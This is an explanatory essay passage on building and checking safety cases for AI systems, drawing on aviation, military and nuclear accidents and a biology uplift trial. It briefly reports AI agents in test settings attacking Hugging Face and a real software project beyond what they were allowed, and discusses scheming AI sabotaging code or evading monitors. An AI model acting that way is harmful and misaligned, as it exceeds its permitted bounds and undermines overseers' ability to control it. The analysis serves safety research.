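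Feakins and colleagues object to relying on tests of a finished system, and their objection applies to DeepMind's case, though they do not discuss it. In established safety engineering, engineers start much earlier, by describing the system and searching for hazards, or potential sources of harm. They remove a hazard if they can. Otherwise they make the harm less likely or less severe, and the person responsible decides whether to accept the remaining risk or pay for more protection. The safety case records and justifies this work.

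One example is an AI system that learns about dangerous weapons from its training data. Developers cannot remove all of this information because there is too much data to clean, so they can train the system to refuse harmful requests. This works imperfectly, so they can add another form of safety training to catch some of the remaining failures. Training a system on people's preferences can also make it more likely to flatter its users, and the developer has to decide whether to accept that side effect.

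If DeepMind had started this way, one hazard might have been a harmful change to widely used software. The cause could be a careless engineer, an unreliable AI system or a scheming one. DeepMind's two abilities matter mainly if the AI system is scheming. The CrowdStrike and Knight Capital accidents would have been obvious examples to study from the start.

Starting from hazards can also lead to safeguards that work whatever the cause. The SEC criticised Knight Capital for having no control just before orders reached the market, such as one that compared outgoing orders with incoming ones. Such a comparison could have shown that the system was sending millions of orders to fill 212 incoming ones, whether the cause was an accident or sabotage. The SEC also found that the firm's risk assessment had largely listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. The firm had paid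 too little attention to how its order system might malfunction.

A hazard analysis can still miss things. In a paper published in conference proceedings in July 2026, Feakins and colleagues give a worked example with two hazards, weapons knowledge and an AI system that deceives its developers about its aims. They set out controls for each during development, at deployment and afterwards. But they describe these as two of many hazards, and their evidence comes from existing research, not from a real system that a company wants to release.

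DeepMind described three ways in which a scheming AI system might cause harm: by sabotaging code, research or decisions. Feakins and colleagues objected that this analysis was informal and that DeepMind gave no reason to think the list was complete. They also wanted DeepMind to explain what it did during training to make each kind of sabotage less likely, which test results cannot show.

### A robotics firm tries to reuse the case

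In August 2026, Barrett and colleagues described a trial in which an invented firm, RobotCorp, tried to build on DeepMind's argument. RobotCorp makes robots that work alongside people, and its chief executive wants an AI coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to help write the robots' software. A team of four played the firm's safety experts and decision-makers for 12 weeks.

RobotCorp had a much more demanding purpose than DeepMind. It counted any death, more than one casualty or a loss above $10 million as unacceptable, while the April reviewers had set the threshold for severe harm at $1 billion. It wanted the chance of such unacceptable harm from three months' use to be below one in 10,000. It would also get the AI system without DeepMind's internal oversight, on which the original argument partly depended. RobotCorp could not simply have adopted DeepMind's argument, even if that argument had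 been sound for DeepMind.

The team looked for felicitous falsehoods, the untrue simplifications that aid understanding, among four simplifications from DeepMind's case. None qualified.

| Simplification | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stealth in AI systems is equivalent to stealth in humans | Defeater | DeepMind had not validated the comparison |
| Situational awareness consists of knowing relevant facts, using them and seeking more | Defeater | Nobody had shown that this list was complete |
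| Scheming causes harm only if the system has both stealth and situational awareness | Defeater | It leaves out harm that does not require stealth |
| Human oversight works as well on AI systems as on employees | Withdrawn and replaced | It contained no quantity that anyone could measure |

None of the four simplifications qualified, which is unsurprising because DeepMind seems to have put them all forward as plausible claims, not as deliberate misrepresentations. The more serious finding is that the argument depended on three of them without enough evidence. Nobody had shown that they were accurate, or that the conclusion would hold even if they were inaccurate.

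The team withdrew the oversight assumption because no measurement could show whether it was right. RobotCorp would instead have to show that its checks catch at least a certain share of harmful changes made by a specified kind of adversary, without raising too many false alarms. The firm could test this by planting known faults and counting how many the checks find. The team had not yet decided what the share should be, but the new claim no longer required human reviewers to outthink the AI agent, which removed four of the ten doubts about oversight.

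RobotCorp also changed its plan to use the coding agent throughout the company. The team limited the agent to product developers and extended the safety case to cover new checks on code and physical robot limits that software cannot override. The team still lacked evidence that the new checks would work, so it replaced the decision to deploy with a smaller one about whether to keep paying to develop these safeguards and collect evidence. The firm could reverse that decision later.

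When the team compared its own list of risks with official British guidance on employees who harm their organisations, it found that it had overlooked harm that people and an AI system might cause together.

Barrett and colleagues conclude that AI companies should give customers a safety case for the AI system as a component, including the conditions under which its claims hold. Suppliers in other safety-critical industries already do this. An inability argument that did not depend on the developer's oversight would be especially useful to customers. But Barrett and colleagues expect such arguments to stop working for the most capable systems, given the abilities OpenAI's agents showed when they broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

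The trial shows that looking for simplifications can expose doubts and lead people to redesign a system. It does not independently confirm the April review, because Barrett and Bloomfield worked on both and the team started from that review's doubts. The participants had no product to ship and no money at stake, so the trial cannot show whether a real manager would settle for the smaller decision.

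RobotCorp made its task easier by changing the purpose of its safety case, as critics fear AI developers will do. However, it did so openly and would still have to make the full argument before deploying the agent. The new purpose was to decide whether to keep investing, which requires comparing the cost of the safeguards with the benefits of faster programming. The team had not made that comparison, so the safety case was not yet adequate even for this easier purpose.

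## What happened when simplified assumptions met real operation?

The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case could show that its assumptions had little support, but could not tell whether they were false. Accident investigators often can, because they know what happened. Official reports on an airliner, a military aircraft and a nuclear plant help explain how false assumptions get past the people who check a system, as do a laboratory trial and two AI incidents from July 2026. Hindsight makes these mistakes look easier to spot than they were, and competent engineers may have found the assumptions sensible at the time.

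### Boeing's assumption about pilots

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS to counteract this. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow, MCAS moved the stabiliser, a horizontal surface on the tail, to bring the nose down. It acted on a reading from only one of the aircraft's two sensors, so a single faulty sensor could trigger it.

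Boeing knew that MCAS might activate when it shouldn't, and relied on the pilots to deal with it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which helped investigate two crashes, examined this reasoning in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Boeing assumed that pilots would easily recognise the problem, act immediately to counter it and follow a memorised procedure, which includes switching off the stabiliser's motor. It therefore rated the hazard "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The rating determined how strict the system's safety requirements were.

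Boeing had several reasons for the assumption. Guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed manufacturers to assume that pilots would act immediately, and Boeing made the same assumption for all its aircraft. It also put pilots in a simulator and moved the stabiliser as fast and for as long as MCAS would. But it simulated only the movement and its direct effects, not the faulty sensor that might cause it. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to study how pilots would respond to the movement, whatever its cause.

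On 29 October 2018, a sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta gave a reading about 20 degrees too high, and MCAS activated soon after take-off. The same reading set off the captain's stall warning, which shakes the control column, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered all but the last few of these movements, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, a similar fault led to an Ethiopian Airlines crash that killed 157. That crew apparently did switch off the stabiliser's motor, but the nose was still trimmed downwards and they had to keep pulling on the controls. The flight data suggest that the motor was on again shortly before the crash.

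The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots' responses. When it released its recommendations, the NTSB said it had not analysed whether the crews had made mistakes.

Boeing studied how pilots would respond "whatever the cause", and so in effect claimed that the cause made no difference to their response. Strevens defends idealisations in this way, but the defence failed here because the faulty sensor produced both the nose-down movement and the distracting alerts.

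A reviewer checking for accuracy could easily have passed the simulation, because the stabiliser moved realistically and the test results supported the "major" rating. A thorough reviewer would have noticed the missing alerts, but every simulator leaves things out, and a list of omissions does not show which ones matter. A reviewer checking for fitness would have started from the decision that relied on the test. To rate the hazard, Boeing needed to know what pilots would do when MCAS activated by mistake, so the reviewer would then have asked what could cause that and what else the crew would see and hear at the time.

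Boeing could have asked this again in 2016, when it decided to change MCAS for flight at lower speeds. Pilots reassessed the hazards in a simulator, and Boeing kept the same ratings. Repeating a check for a new use is good practice, but it doesn't help much if the new check has the same gap as the old one. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry had already found that manufacturers had no method for estimating how likely people were to make errors when operating a particular design.

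### The belief that the Nimrod was safe

On 2 September 2006, the Royal Air Force aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably overflowed during refuelling, collected in a bay in the fuselage and ignited on a hot air duct.

The safety case for the Nimrod, completed in 2005, should have identified this danger. BAE Systems did most of the analysis, a team at the Ministry of Defence finished it, and the company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. The official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), condemned their work. Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, found that many of those involved assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

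A long record without an accident is weak evidence about rare accidents, and this record was weaker than it looked. The early years provide little evidence about refuelling in the air, because BAE's predecessor didn't fit the permanent equipment for it until about 1989. The RAF had also been using the ageing aircraft more heavily since the late 1990s. If the chance of such a fire somewhere in the fleet had been one in 20 each year, there would have been about a 46% chance of no fires in the 15 years from 1989 to 2004.

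The record also contained warnings. Nimrods had leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s, and a hot air duct ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004, while the safety case was still in preparation. People who already believed the aircraft was safe could see each incident as something it had survived.

The same belief made gaps in the safety case easier to ignore. BAE left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", including the one that destroyed XV230, but gave its customer the impression that the job was done. The ministry's team then rated that hazard "tolerable". According to Army Technology, the team's leader later said they had graded an explosion in the bay "improbable" and should have graded it higher. QinetiQ approved BAE's work without reading its reports.

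Either kind of check would probably have revealed the danger. An accurate description of the bay would have shown that fuel could reach a very hot duct where there was no fire suppression system. A reviewer who asked whether the flying record was good enough to judge the risk of fire would have noticed that much of it dated from before the refuelling equipment was fitted. But neither check helps if the people responsible treat the answer as settled.

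Eight years later, in a speech to the nuclear industry titled *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) called military safety cases of this kind self-fulfilling prophecies, a criticism much like Leveson's. He had recommended renaming them "risk cases" and giving the people who fly and maintain the aircraft a major role in writing them. Nobody at the Nimrods' home base had helped with the original Nimrod safety case, and few people there knew it existed.

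### The height of a tsunami

TEPCO, the operator of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, assumed that no tsunami would rise more than 5.7 metres above the plant's reference level. TEPCO's diagrams show the seawater pumps used for cooling on ground at 4 metres, with protection up to 5.7 metres, and the main buildings of the four reactors nearest the pumps at 10 metres. The tsunami of 11 March 2011 reached 14 to 15 metres and stood 4 to 5 metres deep around those buildings. Three reactors lost their cooling and melted down.

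The Fukushima plant complied with regulations that required it to withstand a 5.7-metre tsunami, but that assumed height had received little outside scrutiny. Greenpeace's *Lessons from Fukushima* quotes International Atomic Energy Agency investigators, who found that TEPCO had re-evaluated the tsunami hazard only once, in 2002. TEPCO did so voluntarily, and the Japanese regulator did not review the work.

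TEPCO later obtained higher estimates. A news story on the IAEA's findings (republished by the fishworkers' organisation ICSF) reports that TEPCO responded by deciding to do more research. It took no interim precautions, and the regulator did not demand any. Four days before the disaster, TEPCO told the regulator that a tsunami of more than 10 metres could hit the plant.

Checking accuracy had therefore cast serious doubt on the figure of 5.7 metres, but had not led anyone to protect the plant. Someone who cares only about accuracy can reasonably respond to conflicting estimates by commissioning another study. Checking fitness would have made the problem look more urgent, because it involves considering what happens if the wave is higher than expected. At 7 metres, the plant could lose its seawater pumps. Above 10 metres, water could reach the reactor and turbine buildings too. So nobody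 needed to know exactly how high the largest possible wave would be, only whether there was good evidence that it would not exceed 10 metres. There was no such evidence once TEPCO had an estimate above that height.

The IAEA mission concluded that the designers had considered tsunamis but had not provided enough defence in depth against them. Defence in depth means several layers of protection, so that one wrong assumption is not enough to cause a disaster. According to the news story on the mission's findings, such rare events were neglected partly because of a decades-old belief in Japan that nuclear plants were robust enough to cope. This resembles the belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway".

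### Novices in a biology laboratory

AI developers often test whether a system could help someone make a biological weapon by asking it difficult biology questions. A high score is a proxy for success in a laboratory, and predicts it only if people can turn the system's answers into practical laboratory skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this link directly with harmless materials.

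Researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group, of 76, could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading AI systems from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with certain safety filters off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked on five tasks that represent stages in producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions or human help. The staff who judged the results did not know which group anyone was in.

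The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. AI may have helped with growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with it and 55.3% without it, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task, even when they did not finish.

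Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons why good test scores did not lead to more success. Experts write the test questions and can recognise a wrong answer, which novices often can't. The AI systems frequently suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials. Some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI system. The participants may also have used AI poorly, since they had only four hours of AI training and 40% never uploaded an image. But those who used it more did not do noticeably better at growing cells.

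The result is easy to overstate because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. After the trial, they combined the evidence from all five tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. A developer could not rely on this trial to support a safety case claim that AI does not double a novice's chance of success, because the plausible range includes more than a doubling.

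Like the test network without defenders, the trial was easier than a real attempt in some respects and harder in others. It was easier because participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and the tasks were separate. It was harder because they worked alone, for four hours a day, and could not study the subject at home.

The biology tests may have accurately measured what the AI systems knew, but they were less suitable for predicting how many novices would succeed in a laboratory. It took a trial with real people to find that out. For these systems, a developer who treated high scores as a sign of danger was probably erring on the side of caution.

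Expert judgement erred in both directions. Before the results were known, biology experts and people with good forecasting records predicted that 12% of participants would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. The 27% estimate was about five times too high. But far more participants than expected managed to grow cells without AI, although specialists had thought novices could hardly learn to do this without a teacher. The example safety case for misuse uses estimates like these for attackers' chances of success, so its developer could not assume that all the errors would be in the same direction.

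The AI systems in the trial dated from mid-2025, and participants had GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst-case risk from frontier systems. A safety case written in late 2026 that cited the trial to show that novices gain little from AI would also need to argue that this is still true of much newer systems.

### Two AI tests in July 2026

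OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, assuming that agents in separate environments would work separately. The agents instead coordinated their attack on Hugging Face over several days, as Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

In the same month, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) assumed it could safely give agents internet access during a cyber test, but some agents took harmful action against a real software project. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that staff had accepted this risk with earlier systems and did not reconsider it quickly enough as newer systems became more capable.

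### Were these known idealisations?

The sources do not show anyone in any of these cases relying on a central assumption they knew was false. The table compares how people treated each assumption and which check would probably have helped most.

| Case | Assumption | How people treated it | Most useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX | Pilots will respond immediately and correctly | Boeing stated it, with support from FAA guidance | Fitness: will they do so with other alerts sounding? |
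| Nimrod | An aircraft that has flown for 30 years is safe | A shared belief that nobody tested | Either, by someone willing to find a problem |
| Fukushima | No tsunami will exceed 5.7 metres | TEPCO stated it and later had higher estimates | Fitness: what happens above 10 metres? |
| Biology tests | High scores mean more success for novices | Researchers treated it as an open question | Fitness: do novices succeed more often? |
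| OpenAI's agents | Agents in separate environments work separately | A condition of the test | Accuracy: are they really separate? |
| AISI's test | The risk of internet access is acceptable | Staff accepted it for earlier systems | Fitness: is it acceptable with this system? |

Boeing came closest to using a known idealisation. It knew that the simulator reproduced only the stabiliser's movement, without the alerts, but seems to have believed that this did not affect the result. That false belief caused the harm, since omitting the alerts would not have mattered if they did not change how pilots respond.

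Boeing and TEPCO had both written down their main assumption, so a reviewer could have found it. The belief that made the assumption seem safe to leave alone was harder to find. TEPCO could put off acting on higher estimates partly because of general confidence that nuclear plants were robust. AISI had left the risk of internet access as a residual doubt, meaning one that people assess and deliberately accept. That acceptance depended on what earlier systems could do, so AISI needed to decide again when the systems changed.

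Writing down every simplification is therefore useful, but the author also has to state and support the claim that the simplification is harmless, as with the queue model. For Boeing, the claim would have been that pilots respond to an unwanted stabiliser movement in the same way whatever causes it. A pilot or an engineer could have challenged this by naming a cause that also sets off other alerts, and Boeing could then have tested the claim in the simulator it already had.

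Not all of the cases support checking fitness over accuracy. If a test depends on keeping agents apart, the obvious check is whether they are apart, which is a question about accuracy. A check of fitness can also fail if people define the purpose too narrowly. Boeing's simulator tests served their intended purpose well enough by showing how pilots respond to a moving stabiliser, but Boeing needed to know how pilots respond to a faulty sensor.

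### The false assumptions that did no harm

These cases cannot show that known idealisations are safer than assumptions that nobody has questioned. People investigate accidents far more often than false assumptions that caused no trouble, so the published record is a biased sample.

Suppose a large set of safety cases contains 1,000 false assumptions, 100 that the writers know are false and 900 that they believe. If one in every 100 of each kind leads to an accident, investigators will trace one accident to a known idealisation and nine to unrecognised false assumptions. Someone who read only the accident reports might conclude that the unrecognised ones are nine times as dangerous, although both kinds are equally dangerous here. A proper comparison would also need the number of false assumptions of each kind that did no harm, and nobody keeps that count.

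There is still reason to expect unrecognised assumptions to be worse, because engineers are more likely to work out what difference a false assumption makes if they know it is false. Six cases are too few to confirm this.

A few harmless failures of assumptions have become public because they happened close to harmful ones. The Fukushima Daini plant, ten kilometres along the coast from Fukushima Daiichi, was designed for a tsunami of 5.2 metres. World Nuclear News' *Fukushima faced 14-metre tsunami* reports that the wave was 14 metres high at both plants. Daini's assumption was at least as wrong as Daiichi's, but its reactors did not melt down, and far fewer people have heard of it. The NTSB was also concerned that other aircraft manufacturers might have made assumptions like Boeing's about pilots. If they did, those assumptions may be false for many aircraft that have never had the combination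 of faults that would make them matter.

The biology trial is less subject to this bias. Hong and colleagues registered their design and main measure before participants began, then published a result showing no clear effect. Developers could do the same for other proxy tasks by deciding in advance to publish how well the tasks predict real performance, whatever they find.

Another way to find harmless failures is to search old records. After its incident, AISI scanned about 40,000 transcripts of earlier tests for similar behaviour that had gone unnoticed, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Such a search can show how often an assumption has failed without consequences, if the records contain evidence of the failure and the searchers know what to look for.

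The Lion Air aircraft that crashed in October 2018 had the same sensor fault on its previous flight. A different crew countered several nose-down movements before the captain switched off the stabiliser's motor. He switched it back on, the problem returned, and he switched it off again. The crew landed safely and told an engineer about the alerts. The NTSB later found that this crew had not responded as Boeing assumed either, so there was evidence against the assumption one flight before anyone died because of it.

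## What would show that a safety case has failed?

An accident is an unreliable sign that a safety case has failed, though it is the most visible one. The Nimrod's safety case was already inadequate in 2005, a year before the aircraft caught fire. Nearly every safety case accepts some risk, so an accident will occasionally follow a good one. A safety case can fail in four ways, and an accident is direct evidence of only one of them.

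### Four kinds of failure

Take the company whose AI agent manages customers' servers while a monitor sends alerts to a human reviewer. Suppose its top-level claim is that the agent will do serious damage in at most one in 10,000 jobs over the next three months.

| What has gone wrong | Example | Is a false model to blame? |
|---|---|---|
| The top-level claim is false | The agent does serious damage in one job in 2,000, because bursts of alerts overwhelm the reviewer | Here, yes. The claim could also be false because staff installed the wrong version of the agent |
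| The claim may be true, but the argument does not support it | Engineers tested the agent only on jobs they expected it to do well | Not necessarily. They may describe the agent and the servers accurately and still have too little evidence |
| The case was sound, but its conditions no longer hold | After two months the supplier changes the monitor, and the new version misses deleted files | The model was accurate at first and became false |
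| The case cannot guide the decision | The case covers the average customer, but managers have to decide whether to accept a hospital | No. Every model in the case may be accurate |

A false model does not always lead to failure, either. The company's queue model would do no harm if bursts of alerts were rare and small.

The fourth kind of failure is easy to miss because a reviewer may find nothing in the document to correct. A manager can understand the system and the argument perfectly and still have the answer to the wrong question, so Barrett and colleagues ask managers to justify their choice of decision separately. Poor communication can also leave the people deciding unable to use a sound case. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, expect evaluators to write a short "sentencing statement" explaining why a system is safe, where to use it and how.

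Each failure calls for a different response. If the claim is false, the company should withdraw or restrict the agent. If the claim is only unsupported, the agent may be harmless, but the company cannot rely on the case until it has better evidence. If the conditions no longer hold, going back to the old monitor may be enough. In the hospital example, the company can keep serving its ordinary customers while it writes a new case.

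### Doubts about claims, evidence and reasoning

Defeaters are specific doubts that threaten an argument. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three types, which differ in what they attack. Suppose the company argues that its agent is safe because it completed 1,000 test jobs without serious damage.

- **A rebutting defeater** is a reason to think the claim is false. For example, the agent has wiped a customer's database.
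- **An undermining defeater** is a reason to distrust the evidence. For example, the test software recorded crashes as successes.
- **An undercutting defeater** is a flaw in the step from evidence to claim. For example, the test results are correct, but the test servers were much simpler than customers' servers.

Undercutting defeaters are often the hardest to notice because the evidence is true. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, give an example from the Second World War, when the US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its planes. Returning planes had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines, which seemed to favour armouring the fuselage. But nobody had counted the holes in planes that were shot down. The statistician Abraham Wald realised that planes hit in the engine were less likely to return, so the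 engines needed the armour.

Authors use these terms differently. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), the manifesto for Bloomfield and Rushby's method, also uses "undercutting" for evidence that is too weak.

When a defeater turns out to be correct, the claim it attacks usually becomes unsupported, not false. For example, flawed tests may fail to support the claim that an agent is safe, but they don't show that it is dangerous. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, build this rule into their software, which marks a claim as false only if someone has established its exact opposite. Undermining and undercutting defeaters therefore point to the second kind of failure, an argument that does not support its claim, while a rebutting defeater can reveal the first kind.

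Even an uninvestigated doubt leaves the claims above it unsupported for now. The developer can then show that the doubt is mistaken, perhaps with a second defeater aimed at the first. For instance, it might show that its test servers were exact copies of customers' servers. If the doubt is correct, the developer has to change the argument, and possibly the agent, unless the doubt is minor enough to accept.

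### When can a developer stop looking for doubts?

Assurance 2.0 sets a demanding standard called indefeasibility. The developer must have considered credible objections thoroughly enough to be confident that no remaining objection could change the decision. Developers and reviewers can stop looking for objections once the case meets this standard. It does not require certainty, and some questions may stay open as residual doubts.

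To accept a residual doubt, the developer has to show that it poses little risk even if people have misjudged it. Bloomfield and Rushby combine the chance of a misjudgment with the worst that could then happen. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an apparently trivial fault in the agent's logs is serious, and that a serious fault would raise the chance of damage by one in 20,000 per job. Accepting the doubt then adds a risk of one in two million per job.

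Small doubts can add up. If the company allows residual doubts to add at most one in 100,000 altogether, it can accept ten like this one, which add one in 200,000. A hundred of them would add one in 20,000, five times the limit. Bloomfield and Rushby have four categories for this:

- **Significant:** one doubt exceeds the limit alone, so the developer has to remove it or reduce its risk.
- **Minor:** one doubt is below the limit, but many together might not be.
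- **Manageable:** the minor doubts are few enough that their total stays below the limit.
- **Negligible:** even a large number of similar doubts would stay below it.

Indefeasibility relies on people's confidence that they have thought of everything, and a team that has overlooked a route to harm may feel just as confident as one that hasn't. One remedy is a counter-case, a structured argument for a contrary claim, such as "this agent will destroy a customer's data within a year". A defeater attacks one point in the developer's argument, but a counter-case can start from a different picture of the system and include dangers that the developer left out. The outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case developed three counter-cases. If a counter-case survives scrutiny, the original claim is seriously in doubt. If it fails, the developer has still learned something, provided the attempt was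 serious.

### Can any AI system meet this standard?

One objection is that nobody understands AI systems well enough, since developers know them mainly from their behaviour in tests. Bloomfield and Rushby largely agree, as they think the necessary understanding is currently infeasible for AI and that random testing and red-teaming provide "very low confidence".

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024) proposes building the wider system so that its safety depends as little as possible on the AI. For example, an AI system might fly a drone that is safe as long as it stays within a certain area. A conventional navigation system can check the drone's position and take over if it reaches the boundary. Engineers can understand this "guard" thoroughly, so they can justify the claim that the drone will stay in the area even if they don't know how the AI chooses its route.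 The server company could similarly make it impossible for the agent to delete backups.

This reply works only if a simple guard can detect danger. A self-driving car has to avoid pedestrians, and a guard usually needs AI to detect them. In the fatal Uber crash in Arizona in 2018, the car's sensors detected a woman walking with a bicycle 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and never correctly predicted her path. A simple program also can't reliably determine whether an AI assistant's answer about chemistry will help a student or a poisoner.

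The reply therefore defends the standard for only some of the claims developers would like to make about AI. The server company may be able to show that the agent cannot delete backups, but not that it will never harm a customer. The company could use the narrower claim to justify a deployment in which lost backups are the only serious danger. If the decision depends on the broader claim, the company lacks an adequate safety case, as the standard correctly implies.

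### Choosing the signs of failure in advance

Developers can also decide before deployment which measurements would count against their case. UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, requires safety performance indicators for this purpose (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, 2024). Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars, and Aaron Kane define an indicator as a measured quantity and a threshold, attached to a particular claim in the safety case (*A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, 2021). If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false.

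Most figures on a company's dashboard are not safety performance indicators by this definition. For example, "We blocked 40,000 suspicious requests this month" has no threshold and is not tied to a claim, so no number of blocked requests could show that anything was wrong.

The server company assumes that its monitor will notice damaging actions and that the reviewer will respond in time. It could attach an indicator to each part of this deployment assumption.

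| | Speed of review | Coverage of the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The reviewer deals with at least 99.9% of each month's alerts within 15 minutes | The monitor raises an alert for at least 99% of damaging actions |
| Measurement | Number of late alerts, from the server logs | Number of missed attacks among 300 harmless imitations that staff plant each month |
| Threshold | 22 or more of the month's 21,600 alerts | Eight or more |
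| Response | The agent must ask before every change until a second reviewer starts work | The agent stops making changes until engineers have repaired the monitor |

The first indicator is a direct count of late alerts, so 22 in a month would make the claim false for that month. The company's queue model predicts about 12. A single burst of the kind described earlier would make at least 105 alerts late, so the company would discover on the first day that its model was inadequate for this claim, possibly before the agent had damaged anything. Bloomfield and Rushby call this a leading indicator and give the example of a self-driving car that is supposed to stay a metre away from pedestrians. Frequent breaches are a warning even if the car never hits anyone.

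The second indicator uses a sample, so its threshold has to allow for chance. A monitor that misses exactly 1% of attacks would miss three of the 300 on average. If the threshold were four, this monitor would fail in about one month in three despite meeting the claim. With a threshold of eight, it would fail in only about 1% of months, while a monitor that misses 5% of attacks would fail in about 98% of them.

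The second indicator also depends on a simplification, since the imitation attacks stand in for damaging actions by the agent. Ratiu and colleagues propose monitoring the indicators themselves, using what they call meta-SPIs. For example, the company could record every case of real damage it discovers and check how many the monitor missed. If the monitor catches 99% of the imitations but only half the real cases, the imitations are a poor substitute.

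*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* suggests monitoring during operation to manage doubts about conditions outside the developer's control. Indicators are particularly useful for the third kind of failure, in which a sound case goes out of date, because reviewers cannot find this failure by rereading the original document. They are little help with the fourth, because both of the company's indicators could look perfect while managers used the case to justify accepting a hospital.

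### What a clean record can show

Suppose the company's agent has completed *n* jobs without a serious failure. If each job has the same chance *p* of failing and the jobs are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find the highest failure rate that the record has not made implausible, set this equal to 5%:

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

For small *p*, the left side is close to e<sup>−*pn*</sup>, and e<sup>−3</sup> is about 0.05. So the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is roughly

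p ≈ 3/n

To support its claimed rate of one serious failure in 10,000 jobs from the record alone, the company needs about 30,000 jobs without a serious failure. After 1,000 such jobs, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about three in 1,000, which is 30 times the claimed rate. Even an agent that has a serious failure once in 1,000 jobs on average has about a 37% chance of completing 1,000 jobs without one.

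Stricter claims would take impractically long to test. A critical failure in an airliner should happen at most about once in a billion hours. Testing one aircraft for that long would take around 115,000 years, and testing 1,000 at once would still take more than a century. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that regulators can approve aircraft without such tests because engineers already have good reason to think the design contains no critical faults. If the engineers are 95% confident of this, *n* failure-free hours of testing can justify expecting about 10*n* more. Regulators can therefore allow a few aircraft to fly at first and use each year's failure-free record to support the next year's flights. AI developers can make the same inference only if they have similarly good reason to think their systems contain no critical faults.

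One of the two idealisations behind the 3/*n* rule is that nothing changes. If the company's agent does 10,000 jobs a month and engineers update it every month, no version will complete 30,000. Chambers (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, argues that changing a line of code or a parameter in a neural network invalidates any claim based on past safe operation. In the email discussion that Chambers was answering, Strigini agreed that the assumption of no change is normally wrong but defended the calculation as a check on overconfidence. A record that would be too short even if nothing changed is certainly too short when things do change. The calculation can therefore show that a claim is weak, but it cannot show that a claim is strong, because the assumption is false and favours the developer.

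The same discussion covered a calculation by the research organisation RAND that 100 self-driving cars would need about 400 years to cover 8.8 billion test miles. Derek Jones objected that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day could do it in 14 years. Strigini replied that a large fleet on public roads may eventually show that a car was safe enough, but regulators have to decide whether to allow the fleet before they have that evidence.

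The other idealisation is that the jobs are independent. Suppose the 30,000 clean jobs consist of 100 for each of 300 customers, and the agent's success depends entirely on how a customer has set up its servers. The company then has only 300 independent results. The upper limit is 3/300, or one in 100, which is 100 times the rate it claimed.

### What an early failure can show

Suppose the agent does serious damage within its first 100 jobs. If the chance of failure is at most one in 10,000 for each job, the chance of at least one failure in 100 jobs is at most 100 times that, or 1%. This limit holds even if the jobs are not independent, because adding the separate chances never understates the total. An early failure can therefore count against the claim without the assumption of independence that a clean record needs to support it. But the claim has to apply to each of those jobs. If it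 is only an average over the year, the failure may have happened because the first customers had unusually difficult servers.

An early failure still does not prove that the claim is false. If the true rate were one in 100 and the jobs were independent, the chance of a failure in the first 100 would be about 63%, around 64 times as high as it would be if the claim were true. A reviewer who had been 90% confident in the claim, and thought one in 100 was the only alternative, should be about 12% confident after the failure. A reviewer with excellent reasons to have been 99% confident should still be about 61% confident. Both have good reason to suspend the agent while they investigate, since waiting would do much less harm than another disaster.

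Chance also produces some early failures in any large group. If 200 companies make this claim and all of them are right, an average of up to two will still have a failure in their first 100 jobs. Those failures will probably be in the news, and someone who hears only about them should not treat each one as a coincidence that had a 1% chance of happening.

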